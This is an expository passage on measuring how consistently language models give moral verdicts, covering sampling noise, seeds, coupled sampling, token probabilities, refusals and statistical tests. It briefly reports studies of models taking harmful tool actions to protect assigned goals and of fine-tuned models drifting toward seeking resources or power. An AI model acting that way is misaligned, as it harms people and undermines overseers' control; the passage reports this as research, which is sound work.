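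### How often the verdict itself changes

A model can word its replies differently and still give the same verdict. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), when GPT-4o mini was given the same prompt repeatedly, the number of distinct replies was about 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and 99% at 0.7. Neither figure measures how often the verdict changed. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it counts distinct sequences of actions. In five runs at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 70B produced 2.3 different sequences on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced only one.

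The most detailed recent measurements of categorical judgments come from medical device regulation. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven commercial models to label whether documents satisfied a regulatory requirement as "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki reached each model through two services and sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days, requesting temperature zero wherever the service accepted it. Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and service changed at least one label between runs. On the first day, the chance that two runs of the same prompt would get different labels ranged from zero to 13.7% across combinations.

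Only one of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5, actually ran at temperature zero and without reasoning. Through Anthropic's service, its label changed on 4 of the 70 prompts, and two runs disagreed 3.4% of the time. Through Amazon's service, the label never changed. This difference could be due to chance, but the full text of the reply changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and 2 through Amazon's, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

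Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on one machine, with eight programs sending prompts at once. With software that removes the effect of the batch, every reply was identical. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. This software made the run 18% slower. Each type of graphics processor gave the same results every time, but moving the whole system to a different type still changed 30 labels among 650 identical prompts.

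Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt within a day through both of Google's services, but the label was different the next day on one or two prompts. Suzuki doesn't identify a cause, though an unannounced update or a change of hardware could explain it. If a tester had run all the Monday cases on the first day and all the Thursday cases on the second, such a change would have looked like an effect of the weekday in the story.

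### Many new models have no temperature setting

The other models in Suzuki's study could not run at temperature zero. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna rejected the setting, and the two Gemini models accepted it but ignored it. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* confirms that the service ignores temperature for that model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off, which they can do for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

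Turning reasoning off is not a good way to get steadier verdicts. When Suzuki did it with GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, the label changed on 42 of 70 prompts, up from 14. It also means testing a different mode of the model from the one most people use for hard questions.

A service that accepts the setting may not apply it fully. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, more than 99% of the runs of Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 initially produced identical actions because the service didn't sample properly until the researchers also set it to exclude the least probable tokens. If a model's results are the same at every temperature, the model may be stable, or the service may not be applying the setting. For most of the newest commercial models, a tester has to accept the provider's default and run each case repeatedly. People who run open-weight models themselves can choose any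 temperature, and with access to token probabilities they can calculate how temperature affects a one-token verdict without rerunning the model.

### Fixed seeds and shared random draws

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Fixing the seed can make a model repeat a reply exactly, even at $T = 1$. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the sampling, so exact repetition also requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a free program that provides both fixed seeds and batch-independent results, but doing so reduces performance by about 34%.

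Fixing the seed makes a draw repeatable, but it still gives the tester only one draw per case. Suppose the tester uses seed 0 for both cases and gets "report" for Monday and "do not report" for Thursday. Re-running both cases with seed 0 gives the same two verdicts, so the re-run disagreement is zero and the flip looks systematic. With seed 1, the verdicts might have matched. To measure sampling noise, the tester has to change the seed between runs.

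Seeds are more useful when both cases get the same random draws, a method known as coupled sampling. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed it for comparing two models on one prompt, and the same mathematics applies to one model and two prompts. Their sampler adds a random number $U_t$ to the log-probability of each token $t$ and takes the token with the highest total:

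$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \left[ \ln P(t) + U_t \right]$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its own probability. Coupling means using the same $U_t$ for both cases.

For a verdict with two options, this amounts to drawing one number between 0 and 1 and answering "report" if it is below the probability of "report". If a model's probability is 0.9 for Monday and 0.6 for Thursday, and both verdicts use the same number, they differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time. With independent draws they would differ 42% of the time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, in general, coupling lowers the expected disagreement from $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$ to $|p-q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two probabilities.

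Coupling removes the sampling noise from the expected flip rate. If the two probabilities are equal, the verdicts never differ. If they differ by 0.1, the flip rate is 10%, whereas without coupling the same shift would add 1 percentage point to a much larger flip rate. The tester also needs fewer runs to estimate the difference between $p$ and $q$. In experiments by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, coupling cut the number of samples by 40% for two models of different sizes and by up to 75% for very similar models.

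*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes an existing text, infers random numbers that could have produced it, and reuses them to generate what an altered version of the model would have written. A tester could adapt this method by inferring the numbers from a recorded reply to the Monday case and using them to generate the Thursday reply.

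Coupling works best for one-token verdicts, but it is least necessary there because, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge, a tester could read off the two token probabilities instead. In longer replies, the shared random numbers soon stop applying to the same words. If the Thursday reply has one extra word near the beginning, the random numbers used to choose "however" in one reply may be used to choose "the" in the other. The two verdicts can then differ even when $p = q$, and the flip rate moves back toward the rate for independent draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling had essentially no effect for very different models.

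Re-runs don't provide a matching noise floor for these longer replies. Re-running a case with the same seed gives no disagreement, and using different seeds gives a disagreement rate of $2p(1-p)$, which is usually too high for coupled runs. It is safer to run both cases with many shared seeds and compare how often each gets the verdict "report", since coupling doesn't change either case's own verdict probability. Neither re-runs nor coupling can rule out that the model is reacting to wording.

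## How can the probability of a verdict be measured?

A tester has two ways to find out how likely a model is to answer "report" in Maria's case. One is to run the prompt many times and count the verdicts, which works with any model. The other is to ask for a one-word answer and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" before the software picks one. This takes one request and has no sampling error, but many providers don't reveal token probabilities, and the first word of a reply may not match its verdict.

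### Where the measures come from

Most current work uses measures that Scherrer and colleagues defined in 2023. Nobody can list all the replies that count toward their action likelihood, which is the verdict probability, so they estimate it by counting. They run the question $M$ times at temperature 1 and take the share of replies that amount to action $a$:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[g(s_i) = a]$$

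Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th reply, $g$ is the procedure that turns a reply into an action, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $g$ turns the reply into the action $a$ and 0 otherwise.

The answer can depend on the form of the question, so they used three. The model had to choose A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other. Each form appeared with the actions in both orders, which makes six versions. The marginal action likelihood averages over them:

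$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(z)\, p(a \mid z(x))$$

In this formula, $z(x)$ is the scenario in version $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that version. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six versions equally, but they point out that other weights could change the conclusions. They ran each version ten times for the 680 ambiguous scenarios and five times for the 687 clear ones, for a total of 61,410 runs per model.

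Their third measure, action entropy, is highest when the model is evenly split:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a \mid x) \log_2 p(a \mid x)$$

With two actions, the entropy of the model's verdicts is 0 bits if it always gives the same verdict, 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 1 for an even split. Entropy is a poor measure for paired tests because it doesn't show which verdict the model favors. A model that answers "report" 80% of the time on Monday and 20% on Thursday has the same entropy on both days.

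The entropy of the marginal likelihood also mixes randomness with sensitivity to the question form. Suppose a model answers "report" 90% of the time with the options in one order and 10% in the other. Its marginal likelihood is 0.5 and the entropy is 1, the same as for a model that picks at random. Within each order the entropy is only 0.47, and the other 0.53 comes from the order. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average entropy within question forms and a consistency score, which is 1 minus the part of the entropy due to the question form.

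Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied these measures to 22 mostly newer models, with 60 runs per scenario. They added details to ambiguous dilemmas, such as turning a group of hostages into "your family". To find the size and direction of each shift, they subtracted the marginal likelihood without the detail from the marginal likelihood with it. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking a moral rule. These shifts are not necessarily inconsistencies, since many people think that family ties matter morally. Their flip rate is the share of scenarios where the more probable action changes, so it can't be used as the share of pairs with different single verdicts.

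### How precise is a count?

If 7 of 10 runs give the verdict "report", the best estimate of its probability is 0.7, but many other values are plausible. The Wilson interval shows which ones. For a share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval.

| "Report" verdicts | 95% Wilson interval | Width in percentage points |
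| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 50 |
| 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% | 31 |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 18 |

Ten runs can be too few to show which verdict the model favors. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs, so measuring every case precisely by counting verdicts requires a large number of runs. An average over hundreds of cases can be precise with far fewer runs of each.

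Unanimous runs are also weaker evidence than they look. If all ten runs return "report", the interval still extends down to 72%. A model that returns "report" with a probability of 0.9 will produce ten identical verdicts 35% of the time, and its estimated entropy will then be zero. Rare verdicts are even harder to measure. A verdict with a probability of 1% will be absent from a set of 100 runs more than a third of the time.

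All of these figures assume that the runs are independent and that the provider doesn't change the model partway through.

### Reading the probabilities directly

To use token probabilities, the tester writes a prompt that asks for only a short label, such as "Yes" or "No", and requests the probabilities of the first token. The tester then adds up the probabilities of labels that mean the same thing. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does this with "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes". Finally, the tester divides the total for one verdict by the total for both. If the labels meaning "Yes" total 0.59 and those meaning "No" total 0.37, the probability of "Yes" is 0.59/0.96, or 0.61. The remaining 0.04 belongs to replies that begin some other way.

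Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used this method on five models, including GPT-5.2. They showed each model two wrongs and asked which was worse, 1 or 2. Testing 126 pairs in both orders took 252 probability readings per model, whereas running each prompt 100 times would have taken 25,200 runs. In every model, the labels 1 and 2 together received at least 98.4% of the probability on average.

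Even without sampling noise, the results depended on the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues sorted the pairs into six blocks by severity and used each model's choices within a block to rank seven moral principles. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or which choices were incompatible with any ranking, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and block. A tester therefore still has to present each pair in both orders and average the results. A few repeats are also worthwhile because, with batching, commercial services don't always return identical values for an identical prompt, although Wasson and colleagues state that they do.

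Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, applied the method to dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They gave 32 open models 9,000 scenarios, started each answer with the word "Case", and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They measured uncertainty by entropy and confidence by $(2p-1)^2$. The confidence score converts exactly into re-run disagreement:

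$$2p(1-p) = \frac{1 - (2p-1)^2}{2}$$

A confidence of 0.64 means that two runs would disagree 18% of the time. Confidence differed more between models than between kinds of dilemma. It was very high for most Gemma models and lower for the Llama models, which implies that the same test would have very different noise floors for the two families.

Kwon and colleagues also randomly disabled parts of the models' attention mechanism, which brought the models' choices closer to those of people in an earlier survey. They attribute the improvement to lower overconfidence. But the average entropy within scenarios barely changed, so the models' choices on a typical dilemma were about as predictable as before. The entropy of the average choice across all scenarios rose instead. If the order of the two groups was random, the models may simply have become less biased toward one of the labels.

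The method takes more computation when a verdict is longer than one token. The probability of "do not report" is the probability of "do", times the probability of "not" after "do", and so on, and each step may need a separate calculation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that scoring 300 three-letter airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

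### Both methods on one questionnaire

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used both methods in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, which they have since revised. They told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each item, the respondent rates from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a moral statement. Each model answered every item ten times per character at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

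They calculated two scores, robustness and susceptibility. Robustness reflects sampling noise. To calculate it, they took the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each character and item, averaged these standard deviations, and divided 1 by the result. Susceptibility reflects the effect of changing the character in the prompt. It is the standard deviation of the characters' mean ratings for each item, averaged over the items.

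Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 3.3 means an average standard deviation of 0.3 points, roughly what you would get if one rating in ten differed from the others by one point for nearly every combination of character and item. A score of 108 would result if that happened in about one combination in 34. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04.

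With ten runs, a model tends to look more robust than it is. Suppose it rates an item 4 with probability 0.98 and 3 with probability 0.02. The true standard deviation is 0.14. But all ten ratings will be 4 82% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and the average estimate is about 0.06. Costa and colleagues use a standard correction that makes the estimated variance right on average, but the estimated standard deviation is still too low on average.

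For five OpenAI models, they also calculated the mean and standard deviation directly from the first token's probabilities for the digits 0 to 5. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so a digit was sometimes missing. They gave each missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which slightly overstates the noise, then repeated the calculation using a probability of almost zero instead. Even for the most affected model, GPT-4.1 Nano, robustness changed by less than 0.004 and susceptibility by less than 0.00004. The 20-token limit could matter more in a test where a verdict's label is often missing from the list.

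The softmax formula converts the probabilities at temperature 1 into those at any other temperature, so the researchers could plot both scores as curves without querying the models again. For the smallest models, they checked the curves against 50 runs of each prompt at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and found good agreement. This supports the token method for prompts that ask for the rating first, but it doesn't test whether ten runs are enough at a temperature of 0.1.

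Robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed only moderately. The five OpenAI models kept the same order of robustness throughout, but the gaps between them widened at low temperatures. To see why, consider a single item on which one model splits 60/40 between two neighboring ratings at a temperature of 1 and another splits 90/10. Their robustness scores are 2.0 and 3.3, but at a temperature of 0.1 they become 7.7 and about 59,000. Averaging over many items reduces this effect, but the 33-fold range between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least robust models still applies only to a temperature of 0.1. The stable order of the five OpenAI models also doesn't show that the order of all 15 models would hold at a temperature of 1.

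### When the first token is not the verdict

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option most probable as the model's first token with the answer the model then wrote. On 414 opinion questions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused many but not all of the mismatches. A sample answer in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the prompt included "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the 70B model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

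Those models are old, and the two methods can agree closely. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) ran each opinion question 100 times on OLMo-7B and found only a small average distance between the answer frequencies and the token probabilities. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's one-token choice almost perfectly predicted whether the model then took a harmful action with a software tool.

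Token probabilities may be unreliable when the labels have a low total probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.01, dividing by the total gives 67% for "Yes", but 97% of replies would begin with something else. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared token probabilities with sampled replies because the labels had little of the probability in its test of how well models distinguished real entities from fictional ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between two training methods was 33.8 points with token probabilities and 15.8 with sampled replies. The sampling also used a high temperature, which may explain part of the difference.

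A high total does not rule out the problem either. Kwon and colleagues started the answer with "Case", and the two digits then held 98.4% of the probability, but that doesn't show that the model would have chosen a case if it had written the whole reply itself.

Models that reason before answering need a different approach, because the token probabilities at the end of one reply reflect only the reasoning in that reply. If the reasoning leads firmly to "report" in half of a model's replies and to "do not report" in the other half, the probability of "report" measured from any single reply will be near 1 or 0, although the true value is 0.5. Wasson and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer both turned reasoning off. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned it back on, but other models or tests may differ.

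A tester with access to token probabilities can combine the methods by sampling several openings and averaging the verdict probabilities that follow. For the earlier model that opens its reply to Maria's case with either "Yes" or "It depends", at a temperature of 1, this would take about a third as many runs as counting verdicts to reach the same precision. It saves no runs if the sampled text has already settled the verdict.

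Testers often can't choose which method to use. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide token probabilities, and the commercial services they did use returned only the most probable tokens. For a reasoning model behind such a service, counting verdicts over repeated runs is the only option.

### Refusals, hedges and misread verdicts

Some replies contain no verdict. Jaipersaud and Creager count them separately and split the rate of harmful actions into two factors. In Maria's case the same identity is:

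$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{some verdict}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{some verdict})$$

Suppose 100 runs on Monday give 72 "report" verdicts, 18 "do not report" verdicts and 10 refusals or hedges. On Thursday, 100 runs give 56, 14 and 30. The share of "report" falls from 72% to 56% of all replies, but it is 80% of replies with a verdict on both days. The weekday affects whether the model answers, and a tester who published only one of these figures would hide either that effect or the stability of the verdicts. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated office tasks, the model rarely took harmful actions, mostly because it never resolved the conflict and less often because it refused to do harm.

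Scherrer and colleagues left out replies with no valid answer and set the probability to 0.5 if every run of a question form lacked one. A model that always refuses therefore looks evenly split. If a model answers "report" 90% of the time on Monday and always refuses on Thursday, its measured probability of "report" falls 40 points, from 90% to 50%. They also told the models not to begin with "I cannot", so their figures describe models under that instruction. Sauter and Schirmer kept the 0.5 rule, but invalid answers and refusals were below 5% for most of their models.

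Offering a label such as "cannot decide" makes hedges easier to count, but models may not use it when they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Although "conflicting" was a permitted answer, the models judged the claim supported or refuted in 21% to 48% of cases.

Misread verdicts cause an error that more runs cannot remove. Suppose the program that reads the replies mistakes "report" for "do not report" at rate $a$, and makes the opposite mistake at rate $b$. The share of recorded "report" verdicts then approaches

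$$p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

instead of $p$. If $p = 0.9$ and both error rates are 10%, the result is 0.82. A thousand runs would give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

If the error rates in the two directions, $a$ and $b$, are the same for both cases, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by $1 - a - b$. With 10% errors in each direction, a shift of 30 points is measured as 24, and an excess flip rate of 9 points is measured as 5.8. Error rates that differ between the cases can create a shift where none exists. If the model always answers "report" but the program misreads 5% of Monday replies and 15% of Thursday replies, the two days appear to differ by 10 points.

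The quality of the program that reads verdicts from the replies matters as much as the number of runs. Wang and colleagues checked several such programs against human labels. Searching for fixed strings was right 55% of the time, and a language model given four examples was right 72% of the time. The same model reached 96% after training on 80 labeled replies and 99% after training on 1,000. The labeled replies came from the models and questions under study, so a tester using different prompts would have to check the accuracy again.

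If people label a random sample of the replies, the tester can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve the formula for $p$. The sample should include replies to both cases of each pair, and the tester should estimate the error rates separately for each case, because changing the story can also change how the model phrases its answer.

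## Which tests and sample sizes can show that a difference is real?

After counting the verdicts in both of Maria's cases, a tester still has to check whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. The right test depends on whether the tester has one pair of cases or many, and on whether shifts in opposite directions should cancel or add up.

### One pair

Suppose a model answers "report" in 14 of 20 Monday runs and 8 of 20 Thursday runs. A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the verdict probability is the same in both cases. The best estimate of that shared probability is 22/40, or 0.55, so the difference between the two shares should have a standard deviation of

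$$\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.157$$

The observed difference is 0.3, or 1.9 standard deviations. If the weekday made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.06. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and this one is slightly above that. With 50 runs of each case and the same rates, 35 against 20, the p-value is about 0.003.

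The calculation uses an approximation that is inaccurate for small counts. Fisher's exact test is instead based on every possible way to divide the 22 "report" verdicts between the two days. It gives a p-value of 0.11 for 20 runs of each case and 0.005 for 50.

A tester can also work out in advance how many runs to buy. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a shift of a given size. With the usual 5% threshold, 80% power takes roughly

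$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

runs of each case, where 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, the first number coming from the threshold and the second from the power. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 need about 40 runs of each case. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 need about 390, while 0.99 and 0.89 need only about 85, because there is less noise near certainty.

With enough runs, any difference becomes statistically significant. For example, about 37,500 runs of each case would usually be enough to tell 0.60 from 0.61. Wang makes this point about comparisons between two models and concludes that testers need a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

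### Testing each pair separately

If a test has 200 pairs and the model shifts on none of them, checking each pair at the 5% level will produce about ten "significant" results. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false result. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, the next below 0.05/199, and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those reported. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/200$, and reports the first $k$ pairs. A pair with 35 against 20 "report" verdicts out of 50 would almost certainly fail Holm's correction, but it would count under Benjamini-Hochberg if ten other pairs had p-values at least as small.

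Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free program that carries out these tests, to compare the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Only overall scores were available, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which would probably have been more sensitive.

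Selecting the largest effects also exaggerates them, because some are large partly by luck. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice and measured how their answers to unrelated questions changed. In a preliminary run on seven traits, the share of answers that did not seek extra resources or power fell by 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose that trait for further study partly because of this result, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points. A tester who flags a pair should likewise estimate its shift from new runs.

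When runs are few, testing each pair separately can detect very little. With five runs of each case, even a complete reversal has a p-value of 0.008 under Fisher's test. In a test of 200 pairs, no pair could pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction unless at least 32 of them reversed completely. A single test of all the pairs together is better.

### Shifts that cancel across pairs

The usual pooled test for yes-or-no results is McNemar's. It ignores pairs with matching verdicts and compares the numbers of flips in the two directions. Suppose each case gets one run, and the model answers "report" only on Monday in 30 pairs and only on Thursday in 28. If no pair has a shift, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so a 30 to 28 split is unsurprising, with a p-value of about 0.9. A split of 44 to 14 would have a p-value of about 0.0001.

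The test needs no re-runs, because noise adds equally to both counts. In a single pair, the chance of a flip in one direction minus the chance of a flip in the other is

$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

so the difference between the two counts estimates the sum of the shifts. That is also the test's weakness. The split of 30 to 28 could come from a model with no shifts, or from one that always reverses its verdict in 58 pairs, 30 in one direction and 28 in the other. McNemar's test gives the same p-value for both.

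To detect shifts that cancel, the tester needs repeated runs and a statistic that ignores direction. If $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the observed shares of "report" in $n$ and $m$ runs, the unbiased estimate of the squared shift is

$$(\hat p - \hat q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1} - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{m-1}$$

The subtracted terms estimate how much sampling noise inflates the squared difference. The divisors are $n-1$ and $m-1$ because dividing by $n$ and $m$ would slightly underestimate the noise when it is calculated from observed shares. For shares of 14/20 and 8/20, the raw squared difference is 0.09 and the corrected estimate is 0.066. The excess flip rate is the average of the corrected estimates over pairs.

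A permutation test then shows whether that average is larger than chance would produce. In each shuffle, the tester pools the two cases' runs within each pair, randomly splits them into "Monday" and "Thursday" groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the average squared shift over all pairs. If no pair has a shift, the real arrangement is as likely as any shuffled one, so it is counted along with them. The p-value is the share of all these arrangements with an average at least as high as the real one. With 999 shuffles, it can't fall below 0.001.

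The shuffling has to move individual runs. Chandrahas's program includes a simpler permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each item's difference. For a moral pair, that means swapping the whole Monday group with the whole Thursday group. This works for the average shift but cannot test the squared shift, which stays the same after a swap. The same problem arises when each case is run only once, because two different verdicts still count as a flip after they are swapped.

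With two runs of each case, the test is easy to do by hand. Only pairs with two "report" and two "do not report" verdicts are informative. Two of the six ways to assign those four verdicts to the two days put both "report" verdicts on the same day, so chance alone would produce a complete reversal in a third of these pairs. Among 60 such pairs, the tester should expect about 20 complete reversals by chance. Finding 30 would give a p-value of about 0.005.

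A significant result from this test means that at least one pair has a shift. It doesn't show how many do, or which ones.

### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate the average shift and the variation between pairs at once. For a run of pair $i$, it sets

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{report})}{P(\text{do not report})} = \alpha + \beta x + u_i + v_i x$$

Here $x$ is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ for Monday and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for Thursday. The intercept $\alpha$ is the language model's overall leaning toward "report", and $\beta$ is the average effect of the weekday, both in log-odds. The term $u_i$ is how much more or less pair $i$'s story favors reporting than the average story, and $v_i$ is how much the pair's weekday effect differs from $\beta$. The statistical model treats $u_i$ and $v_i$ as draws from normal distributions and estimates their standard deviations, $\sigma_u$ and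 $\sigma_v$.

If the shifts cancel out across pairs, $\beta$ is zero even though $\sigma_v$ is not. For example, when $\beta = 0$ and $\sigma_v = 1$, a pair one standard deviation above average, with an otherwise neutral story, has a probability of 0.62 on Monday and 0.38 on Thursday. These probabilities are reversed for a pair one standard deviation below average. Consistency therefore requires both $\beta$ and $\sigma_v$ to be zero, and a study that reports only $\beta$ has tested only for an average shift in one direction.

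*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used a model of this family to analyze how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B chose between a safe sum and a lottery. Each simulated participant had its own intercept, but no term like $v_i$ let the effects vary between participants. The fitting procedure also failed to converge with an interaction of all four factors, so the researchers removed that interaction. Moral tests are likely to have similar trouble when most pairs give unanimous verdicts, because unanimous runs put no upper limit on the log-odds.

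The same shift in log-odds can be a large or small change in probability. A shift of 1 is 24 percentage points for a neutral story but less than 2 for one where the probability is already about 0.98. People who ask for advice experience the change in probability, so it makes sense to convert the results back to probabilities. The usual p-value for $\sigma_v = 0$ tends to be too high because a standard deviation can't be negative. The permutation test avoids that problem and doesn't assume normal distributions.

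### Error and preference in people

Psychologists had to solve the cancellation problem for human choices. Birnbaum and Bahra used repeated answers to estimate a person's error rate, an approach known as true-and-error theory. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) extends this approach to pairs of problems that people should answer alike under a given principle.

The example comes from expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice under risk. In the first problem, people choose between a 20% chance of $48 (safe) and a 10% chance of $96 (risky). Either way, they receive $4 if they don't win. In the second, they choose between an 80% chance of $96 with $48 otherwise (safe) and a 90% chance of $96 with $4 otherwise (risky). According to the theory, anyone who prefers the safe option in one problem should prefer it in the other.

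Suppose 10% of people choose the risky option in the first problem and the safe option in the second, another 10% do the opposite, and the rest choose consistently. The share of safe choices is then the same in both problems, so a test comparing the shares shows no difference. But the reversals could all reflect real preferences, or they could all be mistakes. Asking everyone both problems twice can show which, because real reversals tend to recur in the same people.

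Two problems with two answers each give 16 possible patterns of response. The true-and-error model explains how often each pattern occurs with the shares of people who hold each of the four possible combinations of true preferences, plus up to four error rates. Write R and S for the risky and safe options in the first problem and R′ and S′ for those in the second. The probability of choosing R and S′ both times is

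$$p_{RR'}(1-e)^2 e'^2 + p_{RS'}(1-e)^2(1-f')^2 + p_{SR'} f^2 e'^2 + p_{SS'} f^2 (1-f')^2$$

Each $p$ is the share of people with that combination of true preferences. The error rates are $e$ and $e'$ for people who truly prefer the risky option and $f$ and $f'$ for those who truly prefer the safe one. The second term, for example, covers people who truly prefer R and S′ and make no errors in four choices.

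Expected utility theory requires $p_{RS'}$ and $p_{SR'}$, the shares of people who truly prefer R and S′ and those who truly prefer S and R′, respectively, to be zero. In an experiment with 107 people, 43 chose R and S′ both times. With those two shares set to zero, the best-fitting model predicted only 21, even with four adjustable error rates. When all the shares could vary and each problem had one error rate, the model estimated that 65% of people truly preferred R and S′ (95% interval 53% to 76%) and that people made errors about 12% to 13% of the time.

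No one seems to have published an application of true-and-error models to language models. A tester could try one by treating each pair of cases as a person and running each case twice. But the true-and-error model would then assume that every case has a definite true verdict and an error rate that depends only on the day and the true verdict. A language model's verdict probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1 and differ from story to story. The true-and-error model also assumes that error rates are below one half, so the true verdict is always the more common one. It would therefore find no inconsistency in a language model whose probabilities of giving the same verdict in the two cases are 0.9 and 0.6, and neither would James's comparison of the most probable answers.

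### Random output in software

Software testers face the same problem with programs whose output is random. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) point out in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* that testing research had mostly covered deterministic programs, although simulations and other software have random output that is hard to judge. In the same year, Guderlei and Mayer combined hypothesis tests with metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a right answer. They called this statistical metamorphic testing.

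For example, reordering a list of identical counters should not affect the waiting times in a queue simulation, but two runs will rarely match exactly even if the program is correct. The tester therefore runs the program many times with each ordering and tests whether the two sets of times could come from the same distribution. Guderlei and Mayer's own case study tested part of a simulation program that computes an inverse cumulative distribution function, as Rehman and Izurieta (2025) explain in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*.

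Rehman and Izurieta applied the idea to two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random values, so training the same program twice gives slightly different predictions. They trained each version repeatedly, used statistical tests to compare the sets of results, and detected 85.71% of the bugs they deliberately inserted. The randomness in their study came from training, not from sampling a finished model's replies as in Maria's case.

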